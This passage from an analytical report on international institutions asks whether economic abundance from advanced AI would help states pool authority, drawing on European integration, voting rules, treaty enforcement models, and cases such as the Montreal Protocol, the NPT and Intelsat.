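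The American guarantee made this exchange much safer for France. The United States had promised to defend Western Europe when NATO was founded in 1949, and it kept troops in Germany. Even if Germany grew faster than France, it could not easily use its new wealth to attack. This fits Powell's view that states worry about a partner's larger gains only when the partner could turn them into a military threat. The Soviet army was also a more urgent threat to both countries than either was to the other.

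The same countries failed to pool their defence. In 1952 they signed a treaty for a common European army, which would have included German soldiers. The French parliament rejected the treaty in August 1954. By then Stalin was dead and the Korean War was over, so the Soviet threat seemed less pressing. West Germany joined NATO instead, and Western Europe continued to depend on the United States for its defence.

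Economic integration continued with the Treaty of Rome (1957). Its common market opened French markets to German manufacturers and led to generous support for French farmers. The Maastricht Treaty (1992) created the European Union and a plan for a single currency. EU governments can now pass most laws if 55% of member countries, with 65% of the population, agree. But any government can still block decisions on tax, foreign policy, defence or the EU's long-term budget. Any country can also leave, as Britain did in 2020.

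Scholars disagree about why European governments pooled authority. In *The Choice for Europe* (1998), Andrew Moravcsik argues that they mainly wanted commercial benefits for their farmers and manufacturers. In *Europe United* (2011), Sebastian Rosato argues that they wanted to balance Soviet power, and that integration slowed once the Soviet threat had gone. Moravcsik's explanation supports the argument from abundance better, because it makes economic gains the main motive.

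But the timing gives that argument little support. France and West Germany were both growing fast in 1965, when President de Gaulle withdrew French ministers from the Community's meetings to stop a planned extension of majority voting. He sent them back only after the other members had in effect let each country keep a veto over matters it considered very important. Governments greatly extended majority voting in the Single European Act of 1986, after a decade of slow growth and high unemployment. They wanted a single market because they feared falling behind the United States and Japan.

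### Why the large steps followed wars

In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist G. John Ikenberry offers an explanation for the timing. A major war destroys the old order and leaves one state much stronger than the rest. The winner could dominate the others, but that would take a lot of resources, and its lead will not last. It may do better to accept limits on its power in return for rules that the others will still follow after it has declined. Weaker states agree because the rules protect them while the winner is strongest.

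An invented example shows how both sides can gain. Suppose a leading state and the others divide 100 units in each of two periods. Without agreed rules, they waste 10 units per period on quarrels, and the leader's share falls as its power declines:

| | Leader now | Others now | Leader later | Others later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No agreed rules** | 70 | 20 | 40 | 50 |
| **Agreed rules** | 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 |

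Over both periods, the rules raise the leader's total from 110 to 120 and the others' from 70 to 80. The leader gives up 10 units now, and the others give up 10 later, when they might be tempted to break the rules. Ikenberry thinks democracies are better at this kind of bargain because other governments can see how they make decisions and can lobby them. He also argues that institutions become harder to abandon once states have adapted to them.

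The history roughly fits. Britain was the leading sponsor of the 1815 settlement, and the United States was the leading sponsor in 1919 and 1945. Each settlement created more elaborate institutions than the one before. In 1945, the United States made about half the world's manufactured goods, and most of the countries that joined its closest institutions were democracies. But there have been very few such settlements, and 1919 shows that a great war and a strong sponsor may not be enough.

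The bargain also depends on the leader expecting to decline. Suppose it leads in AI and expects its share to rise from 70 units now to 85 later. It would get 155 units without agreed rules, more than the 120 it gets with them. Multiplying every figure by a thousand would not change its choice if it values each unit equally. A leader that expects to outgrow the rest of the world has little reason to accept limits on its power, unless it fears a disaster or cares much less about extra wealth once it is rich.

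### Do institutions outlast the power that founded them?

Realists doubt that institutions restrain great powers. In *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994), John Mearsheimer argued that the strongest states create institutions to serve their own interests, and that these institutions have little independent effect on what states do. On this view, NATO kept the peace in Western Europe because American power backed it, and the Security Council works only when the permanent members already agree. What happened to the UN's planned forces and its budget rules supports his argument.

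In *After Hegemony* (1984), Robert Keohane accepted that a dominant state, or hegemon, makes institutions easier to create, but argued that other states may keep them going after it declines. Institutions give governments information about one another and a regular place to bargain. They also make cheating easier to notice, and being caught can damage a government's reputation in later deals. Building all this again would be difficult, so members may keep an institution they could not have created.

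NATO is hard to use as a test of the two theories because both can explain why it outlasted the Soviet Union. Keohane can point to its established staff and procedures, and Mearsheimer to the influence it gives the United States. The World Trade Organization is a better test because its main founder, the United States, has turned against part of it. The United States blocked the appointment of judges to the organization's appeals body, which stopped working in December 2019. The next year, the European Union, China and others set up a substitute among themselves. Keohane's theory explains why they wanted to keep a way of settling disputes. But the substitute does not bind the United States, which is what Mearsheimer would expect.

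### Could plenty do what wars did?

Wars discredited old policies, destroyed or weakened opponents of the new order, and left a state strong enough to organise it. The expectation of abundance would not automatically do any of this, though it might discredit old policies if leaders came to see fighting over resources as pointless. It would not make the United States or China accept outside control as occupied West Germany did. Unless one of them fell far behind, neither could impose an order on the other.

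Unequal growth could make the country that leads in AI dominant without a war, and that country might then create global institutions as the United States did after 1945. This is close to MacAskill and Moorhouse's first route to global government. It depends on one country's dominance rather than on rivals having less to fight over.

Abundance has also helped institutions in a more ordinary way, by giving a rich sponsor the means to pay for them. Between 1948 and 1952, the United States gave Western Europe about $13 billion under the Marshall Plan, or roughly 1% of American output each year, and required the recipients to cooperate in using it. The aid made integration easier for countries that already depended on American protection, but it did not win over the main rival, the Soviet Union. The United States had invited the Soviets to take part, but Stalin refused in July 1947 and made Poland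 and Czechoslovakia stay out because he feared the plan would open Eastern Europe to American influence.

Governments took some large steps without a war, agreeing the Single European Act and founding the World Trade Organization mainly for economic reasons. But both dealt with trade and regulation, and neither gave an outside body control over a great power's weapons. The argument that abundance would help strengthen global institutions is therefore more plausible for economic institutions than for security ones, though controlling advanced AI would probably involve both kinds.

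The drafting of the UN Charter supports one part of Drexler's strategy, preparing agreements before governments are ready to sign them. Pasvolsky's committee had a workable design long before the war ended, and governments later adopted much of it. But they signed the Charter three weeks before the first atomic test, and it did not mention atomic weapons. Within a year, the United States proposed a new authority and an exception to the veto to deal with them.

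## What limits how much an international organisation can do?

States that set up an organisation have to agree on its voting rules, who can join and how much to require of members. *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) treats the resulting rules as deliberate bargains between governments that dislike risk and want to keep control. Some states are often less willing to join an organisation if its rules let it do more, and greater wealth would ease only some of these conflicts.

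### Voting rules

Most organisations use one of three basic voting rules:

| Rule | Who can block a decision | Main strength | Main weakness | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unanimity** | Any member | Joining is safe, and members usually comply | Decisions are slow | NATO, OECD |
| **Majority** | Only a large group of members | Decisions are quick | States that expect to lose votes may stay away | UN General Assembly, World Health Organization |
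| **Weighted votes** | The members with the most votes | Powerful states are willing to join | Weak states have little say and less reason to comply | International Monetary Fund, World Bank |

Blake and Payton (2015), in *Balancing design objectives*, recorded the original voting rules of 266 organisations created between 1944 and 2005. About 45% chose majority rule, 20% weighted votes and 35% unanimity, which gives every member a veto. In their statistical model, the chance of choosing unanimity was about 50% with five founders, about 25% with fifteen and nearly zero with more than forty, for organisations with no major power among the founders and no focus on security or economics. A focus on security raised the chance of unanimity by 48 percentage points, and being a bank or fund raised the chance of weighted votes by 76 points. States were therefore most likely to insist on a veto in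 security, where great powers have the most to fear from each other.

Koremenos and colleagues offer two explanations that fit this pattern. States that contribute most to an organisation demand the most control over it, and states want a veto when they are unsure about the future. The researchers call both claims conjectures because they did not derive them formally. If the second is right, governments could become more reluctant to give up their vetoes as abundance approaches, because explosive growth would make the future very hard to predict.

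Weighted voting can give one country a veto, as it does for the United States at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble. As Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) explains, some financial decisions need 70% of the votes, but 85% is needed to amend the founding treaty or change members' quotas, the financial shares that determine most of a country's votes. The United States, with about 16.5% of the votes, is the only country that can block these changes alone. When the American share was falling towards 20% in the 1970s, members raised the threshold from 80% to 85%, which preserved the veto.

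In December 2010 the IMF's governors approved a reform that gave more votes to China and other emerging economies. It could not take effect until the US Congress agreed, which took five years. China still has only about 6% of the votes, although it produces about 17% of world output at market prices. Basing votes on output alone would be fairer to China, but China could then block the IMF's most important decisions, as the United States already can.

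*The Global Democratic Deficit* (2026) finds that when votes are weighted by contributions, large economies can steer funds towards the partners they prefer. It finds no sign of this in more democratic bodies such as the UN. Weak states can protect themselves by keeping the right to leave. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans found that among organisations created between 1945 and 2014, exit clauses are more common in those that use majority or weighted voting than in those that require unanimity.

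Many organisations now avoid formal votes. Gould (2016) examined 219 organisations in *Decision-Making in International Organizations* and found a widespread and abrupt increase in decisions by consensus. Consensus generally means a proposal passes if nobody objects. Gould argues that this makes decisions more opaque. Blake and Payton add that the formal rules still matter, because members know who would win a vote. At the IMF, consensus means that directors with enough votes already support a decision, so opponents see little point in forcing a vote.

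In *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, Posner and Sykes (2014) consider all existing voting systems unsatisfactory. They blame this less on the great powers than on the difficulty of designing a rule that is efficient and also protects members' legitimate interests. They propose quadratic voting, in which members buy votes and n votes cost n² units, so the first vote costs 1 unit and the tenth costs 19. A state that values each vote at 20 units would buy ten votes, while a state that values each at 2 units would buy one. Ten states that mildly opposed a proposal could therefore balance one supporter that cared ten times as much.

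Posner and Sykes concede that quadratic voting may be too unusual to adopt soon. It would also give a rich state more influence than a poor one that cared just as much, because the rich state could pay more.

According to Forethought's summary of their paper, they also predict that organisations made up only of rich states should have lower voting thresholds, because rich states tend to be more patient. A patient state can accept losing one vote if it expects to win others later. This is one of the few theoretical reasons to think that wealth itself would make states more willing to pool authority. The EU's use of majority voting fits the prediction, but most members of the OECD and NATO are rich too, and both organisations decide by unanimity.

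Patience matters because nobody can force a state to respect a vote it has lost. *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* models this situation and finds that unanimity is the best rule in a wide range of cases. Majority rule survives only if the outvoted state would rather obey than destroy the system. Suppose that obeying a decision would leave a state 10 units worse off, and that preserving majority rule would bring it 2 units of benefit a year, starting next year. If each year of delay reduces the value of a benefit by 10%, those future benefits are worth 18 units today, so the state would accept the loss of 10 units but not a loss of 20.

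Multiplying every figure in this example by a thousand would not change either choice. But if the state were more patient, so that each year of delay reduced the value of a benefit by only 5%, the future benefits would be worth 38 units and the state would obey both decisions. In the model, majority rule is also more likely among states that usually agree, and the United States and China do not.

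### Why states keep most of their treaties

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, argue that states may keep their treaties because they sign ones that require little change in their behaviour. They define the depth of an agreement as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Their argument answers scholars who had concluded that enforcement matters little because states usually keep their treaties even without any threat of punishment. They compare this reasoning to judging a school orchestra by its wrong notes. An orchestra that stops rehearsing may make no more mistakes if it also switches to easier music.

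Their example is a trade agreement between two states that would each impose tariffs of 100% without it. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each is tempted to cheat while the other keeps its promise. If one cheats, the other can punish it by raising its own tariffs for a time. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% needs a punishment that lasts two periods. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty, so the punishment must last longer. Even a permanent punishment cannot support a cut of more than 37.19%.

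That limit depends on the payoffs in the example and on how much the states value the future. If abundance multiplied all the payoffs by the same factor, the limit would not change.

The history of arms control partly supports the argument. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze their land-based intercontinental missile launchers at roughly existing numbers, and their 1979 agreement allowed their nuclear weapons to increase by 50–70%. The Washington naval treaty of the 1920s required much more. Japan broke its rules systematically, and two American aircraft carriers were also well over the permitted weight. The deep cuts agreed around the end of the Cold War are a possible exception, because they came without strong enforcement. But the Soviet system that would have built more weapons was collapsing, so those treaties may have changed less than they seemed to.

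In other fields too, deeper agreements tend to have stronger enforcement. In one set of environmental agreements, the correlation between depth and enforcement was 0.74. This does not prove that stronger enforcement produces deeper agreements, since governments may accept tough enforcement only when they already intend to comply.

### Why a treaty may stay small

Some states may stay out of a treaty even if every member keeps it. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, uses a simple model to explain why. Suppose that each of 200 countries can act to reduce pollution. Acting costs a country c = 10 units and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of b = 3. If z countries act, each of them gets

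3z − 10

and each country that does nothing gets 3z. A country that acts alone loses 7 units, so none does. If all 200 acted, each would gain 590.

Now suppose countries can sign a treaty whose members decide together whether to act. If three members acted, each would get 3 × 3 − 10 = −1, so they would do nothing. Four members would each gain 2, so they would act. None would want to leave, because the other three would then stop acting and the country that left would lose its 2 units. But a fifth country would have no reason to join, since it would get 12 units outside the treaty and only 5 inside.

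The stable treaty therefore has four members, however many countries there are. In general, the number of members is the smallest whole number above c/b. This treaty produces 2,360 units for the world, 2% of the 118,000 that full cooperation would produce.

Cheaper technology has a surprising effect on the treaty:

| Cost of acting (c) | Members of the stable treaty | Gain to each member | Gain to each country outside |
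|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 2 | 12 |
| 7 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | No treaty needed | 598, because all 200 act | – |

As the cost of acting falls, the treaty first gets smaller. Fewer members are enough to make acting worthwhile, so a larger group could not credibly threaten to stop acting if one member left. Once the cost falls below 3, each country gains by acting alone, and the problem disappears. Barrett thinks most industrial countries were in this position when they agreed to protect the ozone layer.

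In this model, a treaty can include almost every country only if it achieves little. With a cost of 149 and a benefit of 1, a treaty among 150 countries is stable, but each country gains only 1 unit.

Abundance would enlarge the treaty if it raised the benefits relative to the costs, but not if it raised both equally. It might raise the relative benefits when the danger is to people's lives. A country that became a thousand times richer would hardly notice the price of a safety measure if that price were fixed, but it would presumably still value its citizens' lives. The cost of slowing down AI development is less likely to be fixed, because a country that paused would give up growth and perhaps military strength, and more of both if AI were more productive.

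Real environmental treaties are larger than Barrett's model suggests. Harstad, in *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*, reports that they average 25 members and that more than three quarters have over five. One explanation is that many require little of their members. Harstad offers another for treaties that limit emissions but let each country choose how much to invest in clean technology. If a country stays out, the others sign only a short-term agreement while they wait for it to return. They then invest less, because a country with more clean technology will face demands for deeper cuts at the next negotiation. The lower investment hurts the absent country too, which gives it a reason to join.

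Other models also allow larger treaties. *Self-Enforcing Environmental Agreements and International Trade* finds that trade can make large treaties stable, though emissions cuts do not grow in proportion to membership. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, point out that the usual result rests on examples with particular formulas, and use a more general model instead.

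Barrett's result is less discouraging for an agreement between two great powers. In his model, two countries can always sustain cooperation that benefits both if they are patient and each can see what the other is doing. The number of countries involved is a greater obstacle to a worldwide agreement than to one between the United States and China, where the difficulty is more likely to be a lack of trust.

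### Would richer states want the same things?

*International Unions* (Alesina, Angeloni and Etro, 2005) explains the size of a union as a trade-off between the benefits of coordination and the loss of independent policy. Suppose each member gains 10 units from belonging to a union, but loses 4 units for each step between the common policy and the one it would have chosen. A country two steps away would gain 2 units overall by joining, while a country three steps away would lose 2 and so stay out.

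If the benefit of coordination doubled to 20 units, countries up to four steps away would join. But if abundance also doubled the cost of each step, the union would stay the same size. Alesina and colleagues find that requiring the same policy everywhere makes unions smaller, and that more flexible rules can help. If members could vary the policy enough to halve the cost of each step, countries up to four steps away would again gain by joining, provided the variation did not reduce the benefits of coordination too much.

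So far, growth has not brought countries' values together. Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev reported in 2024 that countries with similar incomes tend to hold similar values, which suggests that a world of equally rich countries might agree more. But they also found that countries' values had diverged over the previous forty years, especially those of rich Western countries and the rest. The world became much richer during that time. Abundance could therefore make it easier for governments to compromise without making them want the same things.

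The best size for an organisation also depends on the problem it has to solve. Koremenos and colleagues expect small memberships when cheating is the main danger, because a small group can punish it more easily. They expect larger memberships when states worry about their rivals' relative gains, because, as Snidal argued in his debate with Grieco, those worries matter less as more states take part. An agreement on advanced AI would face both problems, and no single membership rule can solve both.

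### How well do treaties and organisations work?

Steven Hoffman and colleagues published the broadest review of treaties' effects in 2022. According to Hoffman's account for Democracy Without Borders, they found 224 studies that measured what treaties had achieved and combined the results of the 82 better ones. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects their drafters intended, but treaties in other fields, such as human rights and the environment, mostly did not. Enforcement was the only feature of a treaty's design that seemed able to make it more effective.

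This is consistent with Downs and colleagues' view that deep cooperation needs enforcement. However, the review covers only the small fraction of the world's 250,000 treaties that researchers have tested in this way, and an average can hide individual successes.

Many international organisations do not last. Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni studied 561 organisations founded between 1815 and 2015 and found that more than a third had ceased to exist. Outside shocks, such as wars, were a leading cause, and new or small organisations were more likely to disappear.

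Some international organisations survive without doing much. Julia Gray examined international economic organisations in 2018 and judged that about 52% were active, 10% were dead and 38% were "zombies", which still operated but made little progress towards their goals. Organisations that could attract good staff and had more freedom from their members were more likely to be active.

In 2017, Ranjit Lall compared the performance of 53 international organisations, using assessments by donor governments. Good performance was linked to independence from governments in practice, not to independence on paper. He argues that organisations gain this independence by working with outside groups and by doing technical tasks that governments find hard to supervise. Governments might also leave an organisation alone because it is doing well, so independence may not be the whole cause. But if Lall is right,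 the control that makes great powers willing to join an organisation also makes it work less well.

Belonging to the same organisations does little to keep states from fighting. Charles Boehmer, Erik Gartzke and Timothy Nordstrom found in 2004 that the type of organisation matters more than the number of shared memberships. Only organisations with a security mandate and highly developed institutions seemed likely to reduce conflict. Blake and Payton's findings on unanimity suggest that states are especially reluctant to give up control over such organisations.

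### When a powerful member refuses

The World Trade Organization (WTO) used to have one of the strongest courts in international politics. Under the trade agreement it replaced, a losing country could block the ruling. From 1995, a ruling took effect unless every member voted to reject it, and the winner could impose tariffs if the loser did not comply. Downs and colleagues cited this change as evidence that governments accept stronger enforcement when they agree to deeper cuts in trade barriers.

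However, appointing judges to the court's Appellate Body still required every member's consent. The United States, which complained that the judges were exceeding their powers, shut the body down by withholding its consent. About 130 members have repeatedly proposed filling the vacancies, but the United States has refused.

World Trade Organization panels still rule on disputes, but the losing country can now block a ruling by appealing to a court that has no judges. Indonesia did this in December 2022 after losing a case about its ban on nickel exports. The United States did it a month later, after panels ruled against its steel and aluminium tariffs.

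Even when the WTO's court was working, it struggled to enforce rulings against the strongest members. In 2005 it ruled for Antigua and Barbuda in a dispute over American restrictions on online gambling. The WTO later allowed Antigua to retaliate by up to 21 million dollars a year, but the two countries have never settled the dispute. The American economy is more than 10,000 times the size of Antigua's. If both economies became a thousand times larger, Antigua would have no more leverage.

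A great power can also leave an international organisation. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the World Health Organization (WHO) and the Paris climate agreement, and both withdrawals took effect a year later. In January 2026 he ordered withdrawal from another 66 international bodies, 31 of them linked to the UN. The list included the UN's main climate treaty, which the Senate had approved in 1992.

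The WHO lost its largest contributor, the United States, and cut its planned budget for 2026–27 by 21%. When the United States joined in 1948, Congress reserved the country's right to leave on one year's notice if it paid what it owed, but it left with about 260 million dollars unpaid. An organisation suffers most when a strong state leaves, even if exit clauses may reassure weak states, as Daßler and colleagues argue.

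The United States remained in the IMF and the World Bank, where it can veto the most important changes. It also stayed in the International Telecommunication Union, where every country has one vote, because American officials wanted to compete with China for influence over technical standards. A great power may therefore stay in an organisation it does not control if leaving would help its rival.

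### What could abundance change?

Most international organisations are short of money because governments are unwilling to give more, not because they can't afford to. The UN's regular budget for 2025 was about 3.7 billion dollars, or roughly 0.003% of world output. Members could easily have paid it, yet by the end of the year they owed a record 1.6 billion dollars in dues. Greater wealth would make contributions even easier to afford, but a government could still refuse to pay if it objected to what an organisation did. If a few countries funded much larger organisations, they would probably demand a larger share of the votes.

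Abundance would help more with the cost of compliance. Poor countries often break agreements because they lack the staff or equipment to keep them. Rules agreed in 2005 required every country to be able to detect and report dangerous disease outbreaks by 2012, but only about a fifth said they had met the deadline. Cheap laboratories and AI systems that could do the work of trained staff would remove much of this problem. Governments could also compensate people who lost from an agreement, such as workers in an industry that had to close.

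The United States blocked the appointment of judges to the WTO's court because it objected to outside control of its trade policy, not to save money. It could afford to obey the court's rulings on steel. Growing richer may not weaken a state's wish to make its own decisions, and it will make the state less dependent on benefits that other members could withhold.

States also need to trust each other not to cheat, a problem that Koremenos and colleagues distinguish from disagreements about how to share the gains. They note that if a first strike could paralyse an opponent, enforcing an arms control agreement would matter far more than any disagreement about how many weapons each side could keep. Abundance might make it easier for the United States and China to agree on shares. But a generous share would not make it safe for either to sign if the other could gain a decisive military advantage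 by secretly breaking the agreement.

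## Has plenty or cheaper technology made international agreements easier before?

Several times since 1945, governments have negotiated over something that had become cheap or that they expected to become plentiful. None of these cases involved growth on the scale Drexler imagines, but they are the closest historical test of whether lower stakes permit stronger institutions.

### The ozone layer

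The Montreal Protocol of 1987, probably the most successful environmental treaty, limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The most important were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and insulating foam. Substitutes for CFCs were not cheap when governments signed the treaty, although people often attribute its success to cheap substitutes.

DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had identified several substitutes by the late 1970s, but all were too toxic or too expensive. As Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) recount in *There's Money in the Air*, the company stopped funding the research in the early 1980s because customers would not pay more while CFCs were still on sale. In 1985 British scientists discovered a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and DuPont's managers came to expect strict American regulation. The company publicly supported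 international limits in 1986.

DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times the price of the most common CFCs. It was making little money from CFCs, and few other companies had the skill to make the new chemicals, so a worldwide limit on CFCs would give it a more profitable market. Customers could afford the higher price because the chemicals made up a small part of the price of the products they bought. If the CFCs in a $600 refrigerator cost $2, a tenfold price rise would add $18, or 3%.

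The 1987 Montreal Protocol required a 50% cut in CFC production by about 2000. Companies then put more money into alternatives, and electronics firms found that they could clean circuit boards with water-based solutions or skip the cleaning altogether. In 1990, with stronger evidence that CFCs were damaging the ozone layer, governments agreed to end production by 2000. The first agreement had encouraged companies to develop affordable alternatives, which made the stricter one easier to reach.

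Poorer countries had caused little of the damage to the ozone layer and wanted more refrigerators. In 1990, rich countries agreed to pay poorer countries' extra costs through a fund of $160 million over three years, with another $80 million if China and India joined, which both soon did. Members also banned trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, which the OECD has called a novel use of trade restrictions. According to UNEP's *Success in the making* (2012), the treaty's 197 parties had cut their use of ozone-depleting substances by about 98% by 2011.

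The United States had good reason to cut its use of CFCs even if no other country did. In 1988 its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the country 21 billion dollars and bring benefits of about 3.6 trillion, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Acting alone would still have brought about 1.4 trillion in benefits. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that many countries had cut their emissions before the treaty required it, so it may have changed their behaviour less than it seems. This is less likely to be true of poorer countries, where CFC use was growing quickly before the treaty's fund began to pay for alternatives.

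### Kyoto, Paris and cheap solar power

The 1997 Kyoto Protocol required industrialised countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to an average of about 5% below 1990 levels in 2008–2012. The United States never ratified it, although the Senate had unanimously approved the Montreal Protocol. Before the Kyoto talks ended, senators had voted 95–0 against any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or that set no limits for developing countries.

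Cass Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), attributes the difference mainly to what Americans expected each treaty to cost and to achieve. William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer estimated in 2000 that Kyoto would cost the United States about 325 billion dollars and bring it only about 12 billion in benefits. Daniel Magraw objected that Sunstein played down other differences between the two problems, and that cost-benefit analysis is an unreliable guide to them. Maxwell and Briscoe point out that the cost of replacing CFCs was spread thinly over many industries, while the cost of cutting greenhouse gases would fall heavily on a few.

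Barrett warned in *Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol* (1998) that the treaty might not achieve the cuts it promised. Canada missed its target by a wide margin and avoided any penalty by withdrawing in 2011.

Cutting emissions later became much cheaper. The cost of electricity from new solar plants fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2023. Yet under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it, which suggests that high costs were not the only obstacle to a strong climate treaty. On the last day of the talks, American officials insisted on changing "shall" to "should" in a sentence about rich countries cutting their emissions, because a binding target would probably have needed the Senate's approval. Only 13 of the 195 parties submitted new targets by the February 2025 deadline.

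Cheap solar power has done more to limit warming than to strengthen the Paris Agreement. In 2025, the UN Environment Programme projected about 2.8°C of warming this century under current policies, down from 3–3.5°C when governments adopted the agreement. Much of the improvement came from countries building solar and wind farms because they were cheap.

Falling costs can even make an existing treaty shallower, in Downs and colleagues' sense of the word. Suppose a country would emit 100 units without a treaty and promises to emit 70, which gives the promise a depth of 30. If cheap solar power would bring the country's emissions down to 75 anyway, the same promise has a depth of only 5. The climate benefits either way, but the treaty is now responsible for less of the cut, and governments gain no experience of accepting decisions they dislike.

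Cheap solar panels have also given governments something new to compete over. China makes more than 80% of the world's panels, and the United States has imposed tariffs on Chinese panels since 2012 to protect its own manufacturers. American officials also worry about relying on a rival for energy equipment.

### Marshall aid

Under the Marshall Plan, the United States paid European countries to cooperate. It provided roughly 13 billion dollars, including about 3.2 billion to Britain, 2.7 billion to France and 1.4 billion to West Germany. As a share of American output, equivalent aid today would be about 300 billion dollars a year.

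In return for the money, each government promised to stabilise its currency, balance its budget and lower trade barriers. It also had to set aside local money equal to the value of its American grants, and needed American approval to spend most of that money. The recipients formed the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation, which recommended how to divide the aid and coordinated their plans. In 1950 they set up a system for settling trade debts among themselves, with $350 million of American capital.

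The United States could also withhold the money. When the Netherlands attacked the new Indonesian republic in December 1948, it suspended the aid meant for the Dutch East Indies, and some senators wanted to stop aid to the Netherlands itself. The Dutch gave up Indonesia a year later, although they were also under pressure from the UN and Indonesian fighters.

However, American money did not lead the recipients to pool much authority. Britain opposed giving the new organisation power over its members, so its decisions needed unanimity. The stronger European Coal and Steel Community came from a separate bargain centred on France and West Germany.

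Marshall Plan aid equalled only about 2.5% of the recipients' combined income. Bradford DeLong and Barry Eichengreen concluded in 1993 that it mattered mainly because it helped governments adopt market-friendly policies. American wealth made the plan affordable, but fear of the Soviet Union was a major reason Congress approved it, a few weeks after communists seized power in Czechoslovakia.

### Atoms for Peace and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

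In December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their nuclear material to a new international agency, which would share it for peaceful uses. The initiative became known as Atoms for Peace. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, warned that it could spread the means of making bombs, because reactors that generate electricity also produce plutonium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 with both superpowers as members. It never became the large store of nuclear material that Eisenhower imagined, but the United States and the Soviet Union supplied research reactors and training directly to dozens of countries.

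The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, turned this sharing into a bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to let the IAEA inspect their nuclear activities. In return, they gained a recognised right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of help with it. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China could keep their weapons but had to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Only India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

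IAEA inspectors measure nuclear material and compare the results with each country's records. They aim to notice quickly if enough plutonium for a bomb, which they take to be about 8 kilograms, has gone missing. But they originally concentrated on sites that governments had declared. Iraq, a member of the treaty, ran a large secret weapons programme that inspectors discovered only after the country's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. Since 1997 the IAEA has offered countries a stricter agreement that gives inspectors more access to undeclared places, and more than 140 have brought one into force.

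Detecting a breach does not ensure that anything will stop it. On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found that Iran was breaking its inspection agreement. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States later bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

Several countries turned shared technology to military use. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor from Canada, with heavy water from the United States. It had promised to use both only for peaceful purposes. France helped Israel build the reactor behind its weapons programme. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from a company in the Netherlands, where he had worked on civilian uranium enrichment. His network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

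Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced a security threat. But Nicholas Miller found in 2017 that countries with nuclear energy programmes had not been significantly more likely to acquire the bomb. He argued that although such programmes increase a country's technical capacity, they also make a weapons effort easier to detect and the country more vulnerable to sanctions.

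The treaty has probably helped limit the number of nuclear powers. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 within about a decade, and today there are nine. But the offer of reactors was only one reason. American protection made nuclear weapons less necessary for countries such as West Germany and Japan, and in the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop their weapons work. The superpowers cooperated on the treaty because both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. It required much more of those countries than of the superpowers, whose arsenals kept growing.

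### Intelsat

In the early 1960s, satellites were expected to make international calls cheaper and carry live television across oceans. The United States was so far ahead that it could have built a worldwide system alone. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains why the United States instead chose to share the system through an international organisation, Intelsat. The United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat in 1964. It owned the satellites, and its members invested in it and paid to use them.

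The American government wanted a propaganda victory after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite and the first person into space. It hoped a shared system would win friends in developing countries, which the telephone company AT&T had little commercial reason to serve. Other countries also had to build ground stations or let Americans build them.

Each member's votes depended on its expected use of the system, which gave the United States 60.1%. The rules guaranteed that the US share would never fall below 50.5%. On the most important decisions, the United States needed another 12.5% of the votes, which required at least some European support. For some of these decisions, including budgets and contracts, the additional share needed fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5%, so European countries could delay those decisions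 but not block them forever. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

All sides expected the American lead to shrink. The United States agreed to renegotiate later in return for control of the early choices, much as Ikenberry says a leading state behaves when it expects to decline. New rules in 1973 capped the American vote at 40% and ended an American company's right to manage the system after 1979. The United States also used its control of rockets to protect Intelsat, refusing from 1965 to launch rival communications satellites. European governments later built their own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979.

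The United States kept the talks that founded Intelsat out of the UN, partly because it feared that the Soviet Union would delay them. Intelsat later opened its membership to nearly every country, but the Soviet Union stayed out and set up its own system, Intersputnik, in 1971. The Soviet Union had little to gain from joining a US-dominated organisation, since most of its long-distance calls were domestic. The American armed forces kept their own satellites, so even Intelsat's members did not share the parts of the technology that mattered most for war.

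Intelsat covered the world by 1969 and had few competitors for over a decade. Communication then became plentiful as regional satellites and undersea fibre-optic cables offered cheaper service, and after the Cold War the United States no longer needed Intelsat to win friends abroad. Its members privatised it in 2001. Satellites had been worth sharing while they were scarce and expensive, but countries had little reason to own a system together once they could buy the same service from many companies.

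### The seabed

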